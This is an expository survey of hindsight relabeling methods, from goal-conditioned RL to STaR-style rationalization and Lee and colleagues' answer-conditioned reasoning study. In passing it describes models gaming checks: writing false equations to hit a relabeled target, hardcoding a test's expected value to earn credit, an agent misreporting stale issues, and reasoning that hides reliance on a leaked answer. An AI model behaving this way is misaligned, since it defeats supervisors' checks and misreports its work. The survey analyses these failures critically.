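Upside-down learning and goal-conditioned supervised learning train in rounds, with each new policy producing the data for the next. One might expect the lucky attempts to wash out over time, and sometimes they do. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that repetition leads to the best policy if the user cares about a single outcome and always asks for it. In the example with the rare but better action, the policy picks that action 50 percent of the time after one round,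 90 percent after two and about 99 percent after three. (In the gamble, repetition does nothing, because the risky action really is the best way of getting exactly 10.)

With several goals, the result can be much worse. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) give a very small counterexample in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. It has two rooms and two actions, and each action leads to its own room 60 percent of the time and to the other room otherwise. The trainer asks for each room equally often. The best policy always takes the action that matches the requested room and succeeds 60 percent of the time.

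Suppose training starts from this best policy and collects 1,000 attempts, 500 aimed at each room. Of those aimed at the first room, 300 reach it, and 200 of those aimed at the second end up in the first by accident. After relabeling, the first room has 500 demonstrations, and 200 of them show the wrong action. A policy that imitates them takes the right action 60 percent of the time, so its success rate drops to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent, barely better than chance. Further rounds keep it at 52 percent. Štrupl and colleagues prove that neither more data nor more rounds removes this kind of error.

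The damage occurs because training ignores which room the agent was aiming for. Eysenbach and colleagues describe each round as two steps, one that averages the policies for all the goals and one that reweights the average toward actions that reach the requested goal. The averaging can worsen the policy by more than the reweighting improves it. Their correction divides out the average policy, which would preserve the best policy in the two-room example. The correction's median gain was only 3 percent on a standard set of robot tasks, but it was 149 percent when they skewed the mix of actions in those tasks and 62 percent when they skewed the mix of goals. The standard tasks may therefore be unusually favorable to plain imitation.

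*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that these methods come close to the best policy when the environment is close enough to deterministic. A robot arm in a quiet laboratory may be close enough, but a flaky test suite probably isn't.

### Inferring a task from a result

*Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, which treats the choice of a new label as inverse reinforcement learning, makes the inference with another use of Bayes' rule. For an attempt τ and a possible task ψ, the best relabeling probability is

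q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) × exp(Σ r_ψ(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z(ψ)).

Here p(ψ) is how common task ψ is, the sum is the total reward the attempt would have earned on that task, and Z(ψ) measures how easy it is to earn a high reward on it.

The last term keeps every attempt from being labeled with an easy task. Suppose one attempt would score 9 on an easy task and 5 on a hard one, and a second would score 9 and 0. Going by the highest score, the trainer would label both with the easy task. If she instead estimates Z by averaging exp(score) over the two attempts, log Z is 9 for the easy task and about 4.3 for the hard one. Subtracting log Z from the first attempt's scores leaves 0 for the easy task and 0.7 for the hard one, so if the tasks are equally common, the probability that it belongs to the hard task is about two thirds. The second attempt still belongs to the easy task with 99 percent probability.

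When a trajectory is relabeled with its final state, the reward is zero for ending at the goal and minus infinity for ending anywhere else. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* acknowledges that this reward is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about."

The inference assumes that the agent behaved well for some task on the list. This is a strong assumption when we know only the result of the attempt. The agent may have been wandering at random, in which case its behavior was not especially good for any task. And if the reward depends only on the result, every way of reaching that result earns the same reward.

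The formula also doesn't account for luck. The probabilities of the environment's responses to the agent are the same for every task, so they cancel. An attempt that won 10 against the odds therefore gets the same label as one that won 10 by a method that never fails. If the trainer uses Q-learning on the relabeled data, attempts that took the same action and lost will lower that action's estimated value. But nothing corrects the mistake if she trains the policy to imitate the data, which *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* also tries.

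### What happens to the failures

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) object in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* that pure relabeling discards the evidence of failure. Their example is a robot that sets out from A to reach B and ends up at C. Goal-conditioned supervised learning records the drive as a good way to reach C, but not as a bad way to reach B. An agent that already tends to drift toward C will therefore strengthen that tendency with every failed attempt.

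The method imitates each attempt under the new goal, as before, and also scores the actions under the original goal by how close the robot came to reaching it. Since nobody can supply a measure of closeness, the system learns one by tracking which states tend to occur near each other in its own attempts. In the experiments, this approach matched or beat the leading relabeling methods.

Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) examined the related question of whether every attempt should count as a success at some task. Marking some attempts as failures at every task hurt performance when data were scarce and improved it when data were plentiful.

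A record of failures would also help in the two-room example, because it would show which action reaches each room more often. The agent would still gamble when the user asks for 10, since no other action ever yields 10. But the record would show that this request succeeds only one time in ten, and the user could then ask for something else.

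## Rewriting a language model's instructions to fit its output

A language model takes a sentence as its goal, whereas a robot arm takes a position and a Decision Transformer takes a score. To relabel a failed output, the trainer has to write a new instruction that the output fulfills. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, using a method they called *Hindsight Instruction Relabeling*. As far as they knew, it was the first use of hindsight relabeling on language models. The method is now mostly of historical interest, but its main idea is still used to train agents and robots.

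### Text as a goal-reaching problem

Zhang and colleagues carry over the terms of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning as follows:

- the goal is the instruction p, such as "Give the sentiment of the following sentence";
- the state is the query q plus whatever the model has written so far;
- the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word.

The model is then a goal-conditioned policy, and it is also its own environment. Physics determines where a block goes when a robot arm pushes it, whereas when a model writes a token, the next state is just the old text plus that token. Attempts are therefore easy to collect, but nothing outside the model ensures that what it writes is true.

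Training alternates between two phases. In the sampling phase, the model answers training questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem," with enough randomness to produce varied answers. In the relabeling phase, a script compares each answer with the known correct answer. It keeps the instruction if the model's answer is right and changes it to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" if the answer is wrong. The trainer then fine-tunes the model on all the pairs of instructions and answers. Users of the finished model give it only the first instruction.

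This is a looser kind of relabeling than the arm's. A push that ends ten centimeters too far left shows exactly how to reach that spot, whereas a wrong answer to a logic puzzle shows only one way to get the puzzle wrong. The two instructions work more like the scores 0 and 1 in a score-conditioned policy. (Researchers later used the trick of pairing bad behavior with an instruction that asks for it against reward hacking.)

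Wrong answers help only if the model learns to treat the two instructions differently, so Zhang and colleagues added a *contrastive loss*. For each output oᵢ in a batch, it compares the output's probability under its own question and instruction with its probability under those of every example in the batch:

L = −Σᵢ log [ P(oᵢ | qᵢ, pᵢ) / Σₖ P(oᵢ | qₖ, pₖ) ].

Suppose a batch has two examples, and the model writes "(A)" with probability 0.3 under both. The fraction for that output is 0.5, which contributes 0.69 to the loss. If training lowers the probability under the other example to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.75 and the contribution falls to 0.29. The loss therefore penalizes a model that gives the same output whatever the instruction.

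The last part of the method is *sub-output relabeling*. The trainer cuts an output at a random token, treats the text before the cut as part of the input, and trains the model to produce the rest under an instruction that fits it. Feedback on each sentence could in principle expose a bad step. But the script in these experiments checks only the final answer, so an output with a bad step but a right answer gets the "correct" instruction wherever the cut falls.

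### Twelve reasoning tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with FLAN-T5-Large, a fairly small model, on 12 tasks from BigBench, a large collection of language model tests. In one task, several people hold colored balls and swap them in pairs, and the model has to say which ball one of them ends up with. The task gets harder with more people.

One rival method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Another was filtered imitation, which discards the wrong answers and trains on the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The averages are calculated from the scores Zhang and colleagues report for each task.

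| Method | Average, 12 tasks | Swaps, 3 people | Swaps, 5 people | Swaps, 7 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.8 | 29.3 | 15.6 | 6.6 |
| PPO | 34.7 | 35.0 | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| Filtered imitation | 56.2 | 90.0 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the correct answers | 64.1 | 100.0 | 17.0 | 13.4 |
| Hindsight Instruction Relabeling | 67.7 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 42.6 |

Relabeling beat PPO by about 33 percentage points and filtered imitation by about 11. (The paper's introduction gives the margins as 11.2 and 32.6 percent but lists them in the wrong order.)

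These margins call for caution. More than half of the lead over filtered imitation comes from the swaps with five and seven people. A smaller version of the model, trained the same way, scored 68.3 on seven people and 36.8 on five, the reverse of what one would expect, so single scores are probably noisy. PPO may also have been a weak baseline, since Zhang and colleagues tried 16 settings on one task and still found its performance "not quite satisfactory."

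Relabeling also did better than fine-tuning on the correct answers, which is odd because correct answers give the model more information than verdicts on its guesses. The extra terms in the training may partly explain this. On a logic task with three objects, the score dropped from 91.7 to 48.3 without a term that keeps the outputs varied, and to 23.3 without label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence. Leaving out sub-output relabeling lowered the score only to 75.

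No filter in this method checks how the model reached its answer. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the output is just an option letter, a number or a sorted list of words, so a supervisor could not tell whether the model deduced the answer or guessed it.

### Labels for qualities of the text

Chain of Hindsight (2023) also labels bad text instead of throwing it away. It shows a model a sequence of outputs with feedback on each and trains the model to predict the output people preferred.

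In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied labels from the start of training. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it depending on whether its score passed a threshold. After training the model on both kinds of text, they prompted it with the "good" tag to generate new text. The average toxicity score of that text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The researchers compare the method to the Decision Transformer, since the tag acts as a requested score.

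*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) relabels responses to instructions that contain several constraints. Suppose a user asks for a reply in French, with three examples, in under 100 words, and the model writes 140 words of French with three examples. The method deletes the word limit from the instruction and treats the response as a success. It also keeps the original instruction and response in the training data. It chooses failures to replay partly by how many constraints they met.

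Supervisors can judge toxicity, language and length almost entirely from the output, because an insult is equally offensive however the model came to write it. But the scorer can still be wrong, and Korbak and colleagues evaluated their models with the same scorers that had assigned the tags. A sentence that the scorer wrongly passed would get a "good" tag in training and count as clean in the test.

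Code is a harder case. Korbak and colleagues scored Python by how well it followed a style guide, so a neatly formatted function that returns the wrong number gets a "good" tag.

### When the result is only a claim

Arithmetic puzzles seem well suited to relabeling. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) gives an example in which the player reaches 14 from 97, 38, 3 and 17 by writing 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42, and 42 ÷ 3 = 14. If a model stops at 42, the trainer can change the target to 42, and the first two equations then correctly solve the new puzzle if the rules allow unused numbers.

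Suppose a model is given the numbers 3, 3 and 7 and the target 24, which it could reach with 3 × 7 = 21 and 21 + 3 = 24. It writes "3 × 7 = 22" and stops. A relabeler that reads only the final number changes the target to 22. The demonstration then counts as correct because its last number matches the target, even though the multiplication is wrong.

The new puzzle also has no solution, because no combination of 3, 3 and 7 makes 22. Any answer that reaches 22 must therefore contain a false equation. A model trained on many such examples could learn to put whatever number the target requires after the last equals sign.

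This can't happen to the robot arm in the same way, because the function φ reads the block's actual position from the simulator. For the language model, the relabeler reads the result from the model's own text, where 22 is an unverified claim.

False equations are a known problem in the Countdown task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) measures how often the two sides of a model's equations agree. It concludes that a model that can't plan detects only at the end that it can't reach the target. The model can then hit the target only by writing a false last equation.

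Several checks that take little compute would catch the false step. *Breaking Diffusion* accepts a solution only if every equation is valid, every operand is a given number or an earlier result, and the last result equals the target. The first condition rules out "3 × 7 = 22" whatever the target is.

Another option is to have a program evaluate the final expression, as *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) does. The program would calculate that 3 × 7 is 21 and reject the example. This check alone misses errors earlier in the text. A model might write "3 × 7 = 22, so I need 2 more" and then give 3 × 7 + 3 as its answer, which correctly evaluates to 24. The paper therefore also uses a language model to extract every calculation and its claimed result.

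The relabeler could also do the multiplication itself and set the target to 21. That gives a solvable puzzle, but the demonstration still contains the line "3 × 7 = 22," so the trainer would have to correct the line or drop the example.

A supervisor can run all these checks without being able to solve the puzzle, because each step follows a rule that a calculator can apply. Most tasks have no such rule for each step.

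### Failed runs by software agents

Relabeled instructions are easier to check for agents that use websites and other tools than for a model doing arithmetic without tools, because the agent's account of what it observed doesn't change the observations. For example, if a page lists eleven items, that number stays the same regardless of what the agent writes. *AgentHER* therefore requires the observations to support the new goal, in addition to the agreement of two model judges.

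A detector first classifies the failure and drops runs with major errors. A second component summarizes what the agent achieved, and a language model turns this summary into a new request. A different model then reads the whole run and judges whether it fulfills the request. The accepted runs become training data.

Ding collected 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. A 7-billion-parameter model completed 17.8 percent of 200 unseen tasks after fine-tuning on the successes alone, and 26.5 percent after training that included the relabeled failures. Three other models gained 7.6 to 8.4 points. Relabeling all 3,000 runs cost about three dollars.

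Three annotators read a sample of the accepted runs in full and judged 97 percent of the new requests valid. But some of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the requests being valid. When Ding assigned random instructions to the runs, the model still completed 20.4 percent of the tasks, more than with the successes alone.

Ding also keeps some evidence of the original failure. In part of the training, the model learns that a run fits the new request better than the old one. Leaving this part out lowered performance by 2.5 points.

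Unlike Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, this procedure examines how the agent worked, although the version of the detector that needs less compute only searches for keywords. The second judge sees every step, but it is instructed to check whether the observations support the new request, not whether the agent's own conclusions are correct.

One of Ding's examples shows the difference. The agent had to list which of a user's open issues on a software project had gone 30 days without an update. It found eleven open issues, and a filter showed that eight had recent updates. That left three stale ones, but the agent reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found."

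The relabeled request was to list all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, because the page had returned eleven issues with that information. However, the agent's final message still mentions only eight issues and is still wrong about the old ones. Much as with "3 × 7 = 22", the new goal removes the question that would have exposed the mistake but leaves the mistake in the demonstration.

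The two-judge requirement also has a gap. If no relabeling attempt passes both judges, a fallback can accept a request based on the first model's confidence alone, which only has to reach 80 percent of the usual threshold.

A more direct test is to have the agent attempt the new task. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that collects written recipes from an agent's experience. A language model invents a task that a failed run would have solved, and the agent then attempts that task from scratch. About half of the failed runs turn into successes this way.

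The labels in the other half weren't necessarily bad, since an agent may act differently when given a different instruction. But a fresh attempt produces behavior that responds to the new task, and it filters out some results that depended on luck. It protects less against a bad method that works every time. On the puzzle with target 22, a second attempt could produce the same false equation, and a grader that checks only the last number would pass it again.

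### Robots judged by the last frame

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions raises the same problem, except that the relabeler has to work from images. In an early version, a simulated agent lifted one of ten objects, and a model that handles images and text then named the object from the final image alone (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023, *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*).

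Only 54.7 percent of the labels contained the right name, but the agent trained on them lifted the requested object 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent before training and 97.9 percent with perfect labels. Scattered labeling errors evidently did limited damage. A relabeler that approves every false last equation is more dangerous, because it makes the same mistake each time and more data reinforces it.

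*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* relabels each attempt using video of all of it. In its test, a real robot arm had to put a green container in a bowl. The initial policy had learned nine other tasks from demonstrations, and it often grabbed a roll of tape instead. When such an attempt is relabeled "pick up the tape," the robot learns from it which object is the tape. After 160 attempts, the robot succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a common method that compares attempts at the same task and learns nothing when all of them fail. Each figure comes from a single training run.

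In a simulated task of closing a microwave, shuffling the new instructions among the groups of attempts reduced success from 94 percent to zero, which shows that the labels themselves mattered. The same work also adapted Hindsight Instruction Relabeling to simulated robot tasks, where it succeeded 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for GRPO and 29.1 percent for the new method.

Before proposing an instruction, the labeling model must confirm that the gripper touched something. A later prompt includes a warning that a plausible account of events is not evidence that the robot completed the task. These are sensible precautions against invented successes, but the final verdict depends on whether the last frame shows the right objects in the right places. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the bowl would pass if the instruction doesn't mention the glass.

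### Using the outcome only to assign credit

A trainer can also use the outcome of an attempt without turning the attempt into a new demonstration. *RELACE* (2026), a method for agents that work through many steps, adds the final observation to the context of each earlier step. It then measures the probability of the action the agent took, with and without that observation. If the model's probabilities are accurate, Bayes' rule implies that an action that is more probable with the observation made the outcome more likely.

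The agent never has access to the outcome when it acts, and the original task's reward doesn't change, so a run that ends at 22 still counts as a failure to reach 24.

This removes the false demonstration, but the trainer still doesn't know whether a successful method was acceptable. Copying a test's expected value into a program makes the test much more likely to pass, so an agent could earn as much credit for that edit as for a real repair.

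## Training on reasoning written with the answer in view

A trainer can show the model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it, instead of relabeling a failure. Zelikman and colleagues did this in *STaR*, and developers still use the method. But in July 2026 Lee and colleagues reported a controlled experiment in which training on reasoning written toward a known answer seriously damaged the model, even though every example ended in the right answer.

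### The loop and its second step

STaR needs a language model, many questions with known answers, and a handful of worked examples. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. If the answer is right, the trainer keeps the reasoning.
3. If the answer is wrong, the trainer marks the correct answer in the question and has the model write new reasoning. She keeps this reasoning if it ends in the correct answer, and removes the mark.
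4. She fine-tunes the original model on everything she has kept and uses the result in the next round.

One worked example for the third step asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The answer "grocery cart" has "CORRECT" next to it, and the reasoning given is that groceries go in a cart before the shopper pays.

Without this step, the model gets no training data from problems it never solves, so it stops improving once it can solve no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues call the step rationalization and argue that a model can find useful reasoning more easily when it already knows the answer.

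They tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, and GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone, no reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

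On CommonsenseQA, the full method nearly matched GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger that had been fine-tuned on the answers and scored 73.0. Hints also helped the model learn addition faster. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent. Without them, the model had to master each length of number before it made progress on the next. But hints hardly helped with the word problems, where they supplied reasoning for only 0.5 percent of the training questions.

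Zelikman and colleagues also collected correct answers with bad reasoning, some of which only restated the question. The strangest cases came from a version in which they left some hints in the training data so that the model would not forget how to use them. One question asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued for the airport but then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station," which was the marked answer.

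This kind of error was one reason other researchers dropped the second step. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) report in *Beyond Human Data* that, in preliminary experiments, the step substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. They instead sampled many unaided solutions to each problem. Zelikman and colleagues had found that more random sampling made GPT-J worse, for much the same reason, but Singh and colleagues used the larger PaLM 2 models.

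### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, explain what is wrong with hinted reasoning in terms of probability. The data contain a question x and an answer y, but the reasoning z that connects them is hidden. The model's chance of answering correctly is a sum over all the reasoning it might write:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | z, x).

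To raise the logarithm of this chance, the trainer should use reasoning drawn from p(z | x, y). By Bayes' rule, that is the reasoning the model writes unaided, keeping only the attempts that reach the right answer. If the model reaches the right answer by a sound method in 2 percent of its attempts and by a lucky guess in 1 percent, two thirds of the training data for this question should show the sound method. A model that has seen the answer may instead argue backward from it every time, even if it would almost never write that argument unaided.

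Their method, TRICE, corrects for this by using hinted reasoning only temporarily. It stores one piece of reasoning per question, which may at first come from a hint. In each round the model tries again without the hint, and if it succeeds, the new reasoning replaces the old. TRICE also corrects a second bias. STaR in effect raises p(y | x) rather than its logarithm, which multiplies each question's influence by the model's current chance of solving it. A question the model solves 2 percent of the time therefore counts a fortieth as much as one it solves 80 percent of the time.

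With a PaLM 2 model, TRICE scored 74.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 53.5 for STaR, and 72.8 percent on a set of 27 harder reasoning tasks, compared with 62.0. STaR never found correct reasoning for about a fifth of the GSM8K training questions, while TRICE missed about 1 percent. TRICE also samples new reasoning far more often, so better handling of hints explains only part of the gain. Sampling several unaided attempts and keeping the correct ones beat both methods on GSM8K, with 77.9 percent, but scored only 64.6 on the harder tasks.

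Phan and colleagues also tried training the hinted model to write more useful reasoning. It learned to write almost exactly what the unaided model would have written, including the mistakes, and then paste in the correct answer at the end. TRICE avoids this, but because it checks only the answer, it would still keep the lucky guess in the example above.

### Changing only the prompt

None of this work measured the effect of answer-conditioning by itself, because STaR uses hints only on the problems the model fails, which are also the hardest. To separate answer-conditioning from difficulty, Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One was the usual instruction to solve the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for the reasoning that reaches it.

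The model made two attempts at each problem under each prompt. A program checked the final answers, and Lee and colleagues kept the first correct attempt for each prompt. They used only the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced a correct solution. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind reasoning and another on the answer-conditioned reasoning, with the answer removed from the training prompt.

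The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs. Neither copy saw any answers during the tests.

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, harder competition problems | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 54.8 | 54.0 |
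| GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice science questions | 37.6 | 40.2 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500. Fine-tuning on the answer-blind data therefore produced no measurable gain, while fine-tuning on the answer-conditioned data lowered its score by about 16 points. The loss was larger on harder problems. AIME has only 60 problems across the two years, but the gap there was at least 26 points in every run.

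Length does not explain the result. The answer-conditioned reasoning was about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind solution to the length of its counterpart and trained a model on the shortened versions. The model scored 95.0 on MATH-500.

About half of the gap in MATH-500 scores came from problems that the model trained on answer-conditioned reasoning did not finish. In one run, it gave no complete, readable answer to 42 of the 500 problems, compared with 4 for the other model. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens did not fix this, since the total gap was still about 16 points. Even on problems that both models finished, it scored 7 to 10 points lower.

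The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that these tests require little derivation because the model only has to select an option. This fits the original STaR results, in which hints helped most on a multiple-choice test. But both of Lee's models were trained on mathematics, so the comparison does not show that answer-conditioned training on multiple-choice questions would be harmless.

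### Where the answer first appears

Answer-conditioned solutions tended to state the answer earlier than answer-blind ones. The correct answer appeared within the first 5 percent of the text in 42 percent of the answer-conditioned solutions, compared with 13 percent of the answer-blind ones.

Lee and colleagues therefore split the answer-conditioned solutions into 438 that gave the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning and 497 that gave it later or not at all. They trained a separate model on each group. Because the two groups contained different problems, they also trained two comparison models, one on the answer-blind solutions to each group's problems. The scores below are for MATH-500 in one run.

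| Answer-conditioned solutions | Score | Answer-blind solutions to the same problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the first fifth | 64.2 | 94.0 |
| Answer later or never | 86.2 | 94.8 |

The early answers caused most of the drop in score, although the other group still lowered it by more than 8 points. Two further runs gave the same ordering, with somewhat smaller gaps. The model trained on the early answers also failed to finish more often, giving no readable answer to 15.4 percent of the problems, compared with 1.6 percent for the model trained on the other group.

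Lee and colleagues then took the 438 early-answer solutions and deleted the line in each that first stated the answer. This removed about 1.4 percent of the text in a typical solution, but the score rose from 64.2 to 88.8.

This is a surprisingly large effect for such a small cut, and it casts some doubt on the idea that the model had written a worthless argument backward from the answer. Most of the remaining text must have been usable, since a model trained on it did fairly well. The harmful lesson may have been to announce an answer before doing any work. During training, the announced answer was always right because it came from the prompt. In a test, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so a model with this habit starts with a guess that it then has to justify or abandon.

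Stating the answer early is not harmful in itself. Nearly half of the answer-blind solutions to the same 438 problems also stated the answer in their first fifth, and the model trained on them scored 94.0. A model that solves an easy problem quickly and then checks its work also states the answer early, but its solution shows where the answer came from.

The habit of giving the answer early carried over to the tests, where the model had no answer to copy. On problems that both models solved, the one trained on answer-conditioned reasoning gave its answer in the first fifth of the text 45 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the other. Part of this difference comes from its longer solutions, since a fifth of a longer solution contains more text. When Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of characters instead, the difference shrank to between 2 and 4 percentage points.

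### Seeing the answer and arguing toward it

The prompt in the main experiment both showed the answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. Lee and colleagues varied the instruction while keeping the answer visible. When they told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the penalty on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning toward the answer, which they call the out-of-band condition, the penalty was 0.7 points.

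Most of the harm therefore came from the request to argue toward the answer. A difference of 0.7 is too small to mean much, especially since two of the conditions compared used a memory-saving form of training, and an answer-blind run trained that way scored about a point higher than usual.

The results on these 935 problems are not enough to conclude that careful prompt wording makes it safe to show the answer, because Qwen3-8B could solve all of them unaided. It could ignore the answer and work as usual, which it can't do on a problem it is unable to solve. A hint that doesn't affect the reasoning does no harm, but it also doesn't help with the failures that Zelikman and colleagues introduced hints to address.

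Lee and colleagues also tested that use, adding hinted solutions to the correct answer-blind ones only for problems the model had failed, as in STaR. The hinted solutions made up 46 percent of the data. The model scored 91.2 on MATH-500, compared with 95.2 when it trained on the answer-blind solutions alone. A weaker model's score fell by 1.5 points. These drops are smaller than in the main experiment, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the additional problems taught the model something useful, but both models still did better without the hinted solutions.

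### How far the result extends

Lee and colleagues trained eight reasoning models, each on its own output, and the penalty varied widely. The smallest Qwen3 model they tested lost almost 30 points, while a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters lost about 1. The loss correlated closely (0.96) with how much more often a model stated the answer early when it could see the answer, which is simple to measure before any training. For one model from a different developer, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points and observed 17.6. Eight models are too few to establish a precise law, and Lee and colleagues discarded a ninth because both of its trained versions broke down.

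The harm also occurs in *distillation*, which is training a model on reasoning that a different model wrote. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when the answer-conditioned solutions came from a Nemotron model and 10.2 when they came from a GLM model. Results for a much smaller student were erratic. Over three runs, it lost 16.8 points, gained 0.2 and lost 4.0.

The result was similar in programming. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 379 short programming tasks, with and without a correct program in the prompt, and all the solutions passed their tests. The model trained on solutions written without the correct program solved 68.3 percent of a set of new tasks, compared with 58.8 percent for the model trained on solutions written with it. A supervisor who trains her agent on diagnoses written with the finished patch in view could therefore make it worse at finding the next fault.

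Models that already did well on the tests could lose the most. But one weaker model improved with both kinds of data, from 79.6 on MATH-500 before training to 89.7 after training on answer-blind reasoning and 82.4 after training on answer-conditioned reasoning. A developer who tried only answer-conditioned data would see a gain of almost three points and might never learn that answer-blind data would have added another seven.

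### Problems the model never solves

The simplest fix is to generate the reasoning without the answer and use the answer only to filter it. This works as long as the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a 47 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in a thousand, the chance falls to 6 percent, and if it never succeeds, more sampling doesn't help.

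Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, gave Qwen3-32B 64 attempts at each problem from AIME 2025 and found that it never solved about 13 percent of the hard ones. For these problems, they use the known answer but try to limit its influence. They take a failed solution and find the step in its first third where the model's uncertainty rises most sharply. They keep the text before that step, which the model wrote without seeing the answer, then show it the answer and have it continue.

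A filter then looks for steps that jump to the answer. For each step t, it calculates

Rₜ = (how surprising step t is) / (how uncertain the answer still is after step t + 0.01).

Both quantities come from the model that wrote the solution. The first is the step's perplexity, and the second is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. An ordinary step might have a perplexity of 1.5 and leave the uncertainty at 2, which gives a ratio of about 0.75. An unexpected step that settles the answer might have a perplexity of 6 and leave the uncertainty at 0.02, which gives a ratio of 200. The filter ignores the last two steps, where the answer normally appears, and discards the 20% of solutions with the highest peak ratios.

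Zhang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results. It scored 54.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 34.2 percent for a model trained on unaided solutions from the same number of attempts. Without the filter, it scored 42.1 percent.

Even the unfiltered version beat unaided sampling, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but the two experiments make different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of reasoning about the same problems, all of which the model could solve. *HEAL* mostly compares flawed reasoning about very hard problems with no reasoning about them at all. The student in *HEAL* was also weak, scoring 19.2 percent before training, and it studied the easier, unaided solutions first. Without this ordering, the student's score after training dropped to 43.3 percent. Answer-conditioned reasoning may well be worth having when the student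 is weak and the alternative is no reasoning at all.

The filter misses some flawed solutions and rejects some acceptable ones. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge samples of 30 solutions. It found invalid reasoning or shortcuts in 8 of 30 repaired solutions before filtering, 3 of 30 after filtering, and 1 of 30 unaided solutions. These samples are small, but if the rate of 3 in 30 holds for all 2,544 repaired solutions in the training set, about 250 of them are still flawed. Of 30 rejected solutions, 13 were acceptable. Zhang and colleagues describe the filter as a heuristic that does not verify individual steps, and a fluent but false argument could easily pass it.

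Another option is to have a model read the reasoning and reject any that relies on the answer. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*. They trained a model at the security company CrowdStrike to classify alerts as malicious or benign. When they gave the model hints on the alerts it got wrong, it often wrote that "the answer is provided" and concluded accordingly. They then wrote a more detailed prompt and added a judge model that kept only reasoning that read like independent analysis.

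That removes the most obvious cases, but reasoning that relied on the hint can still read like independent analysis. Such a judge might favor the models that are best at hiding their use of the hint. Leaving out the hints would not fully solve the problem either, because a model that guesses between two labels will be right about half the time on a balanced set. Zelikman and colleagues had already warned that such tasks produce many poor explanations that pass the filter.

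Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to report when a cue in the prompt, such as a leaked answer key, has changed their answer. This makes the reasoning more honest, but learning to report a copied answer does not teach a model how to work out the answer itself.

### What someone with only an answer key can catch

Every harmful example in Lee's experiment had a correct answer. This is the experiment's most troubling result for a supervisor who can check answers but not reasoning, because even a stricter answer checker would not have caught those examples.

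She can still control how the reasoning is produced. She can find out whether the prompt contained the answer without understanding the mathematics, and she can count how often the answer appears near the beginning with a simple text search. In the programming experiment, a search for fragments of the correct program would have been even more revealing, since 92 percent of the answer-conditioned solutions quoted one somewhere in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent of the others.

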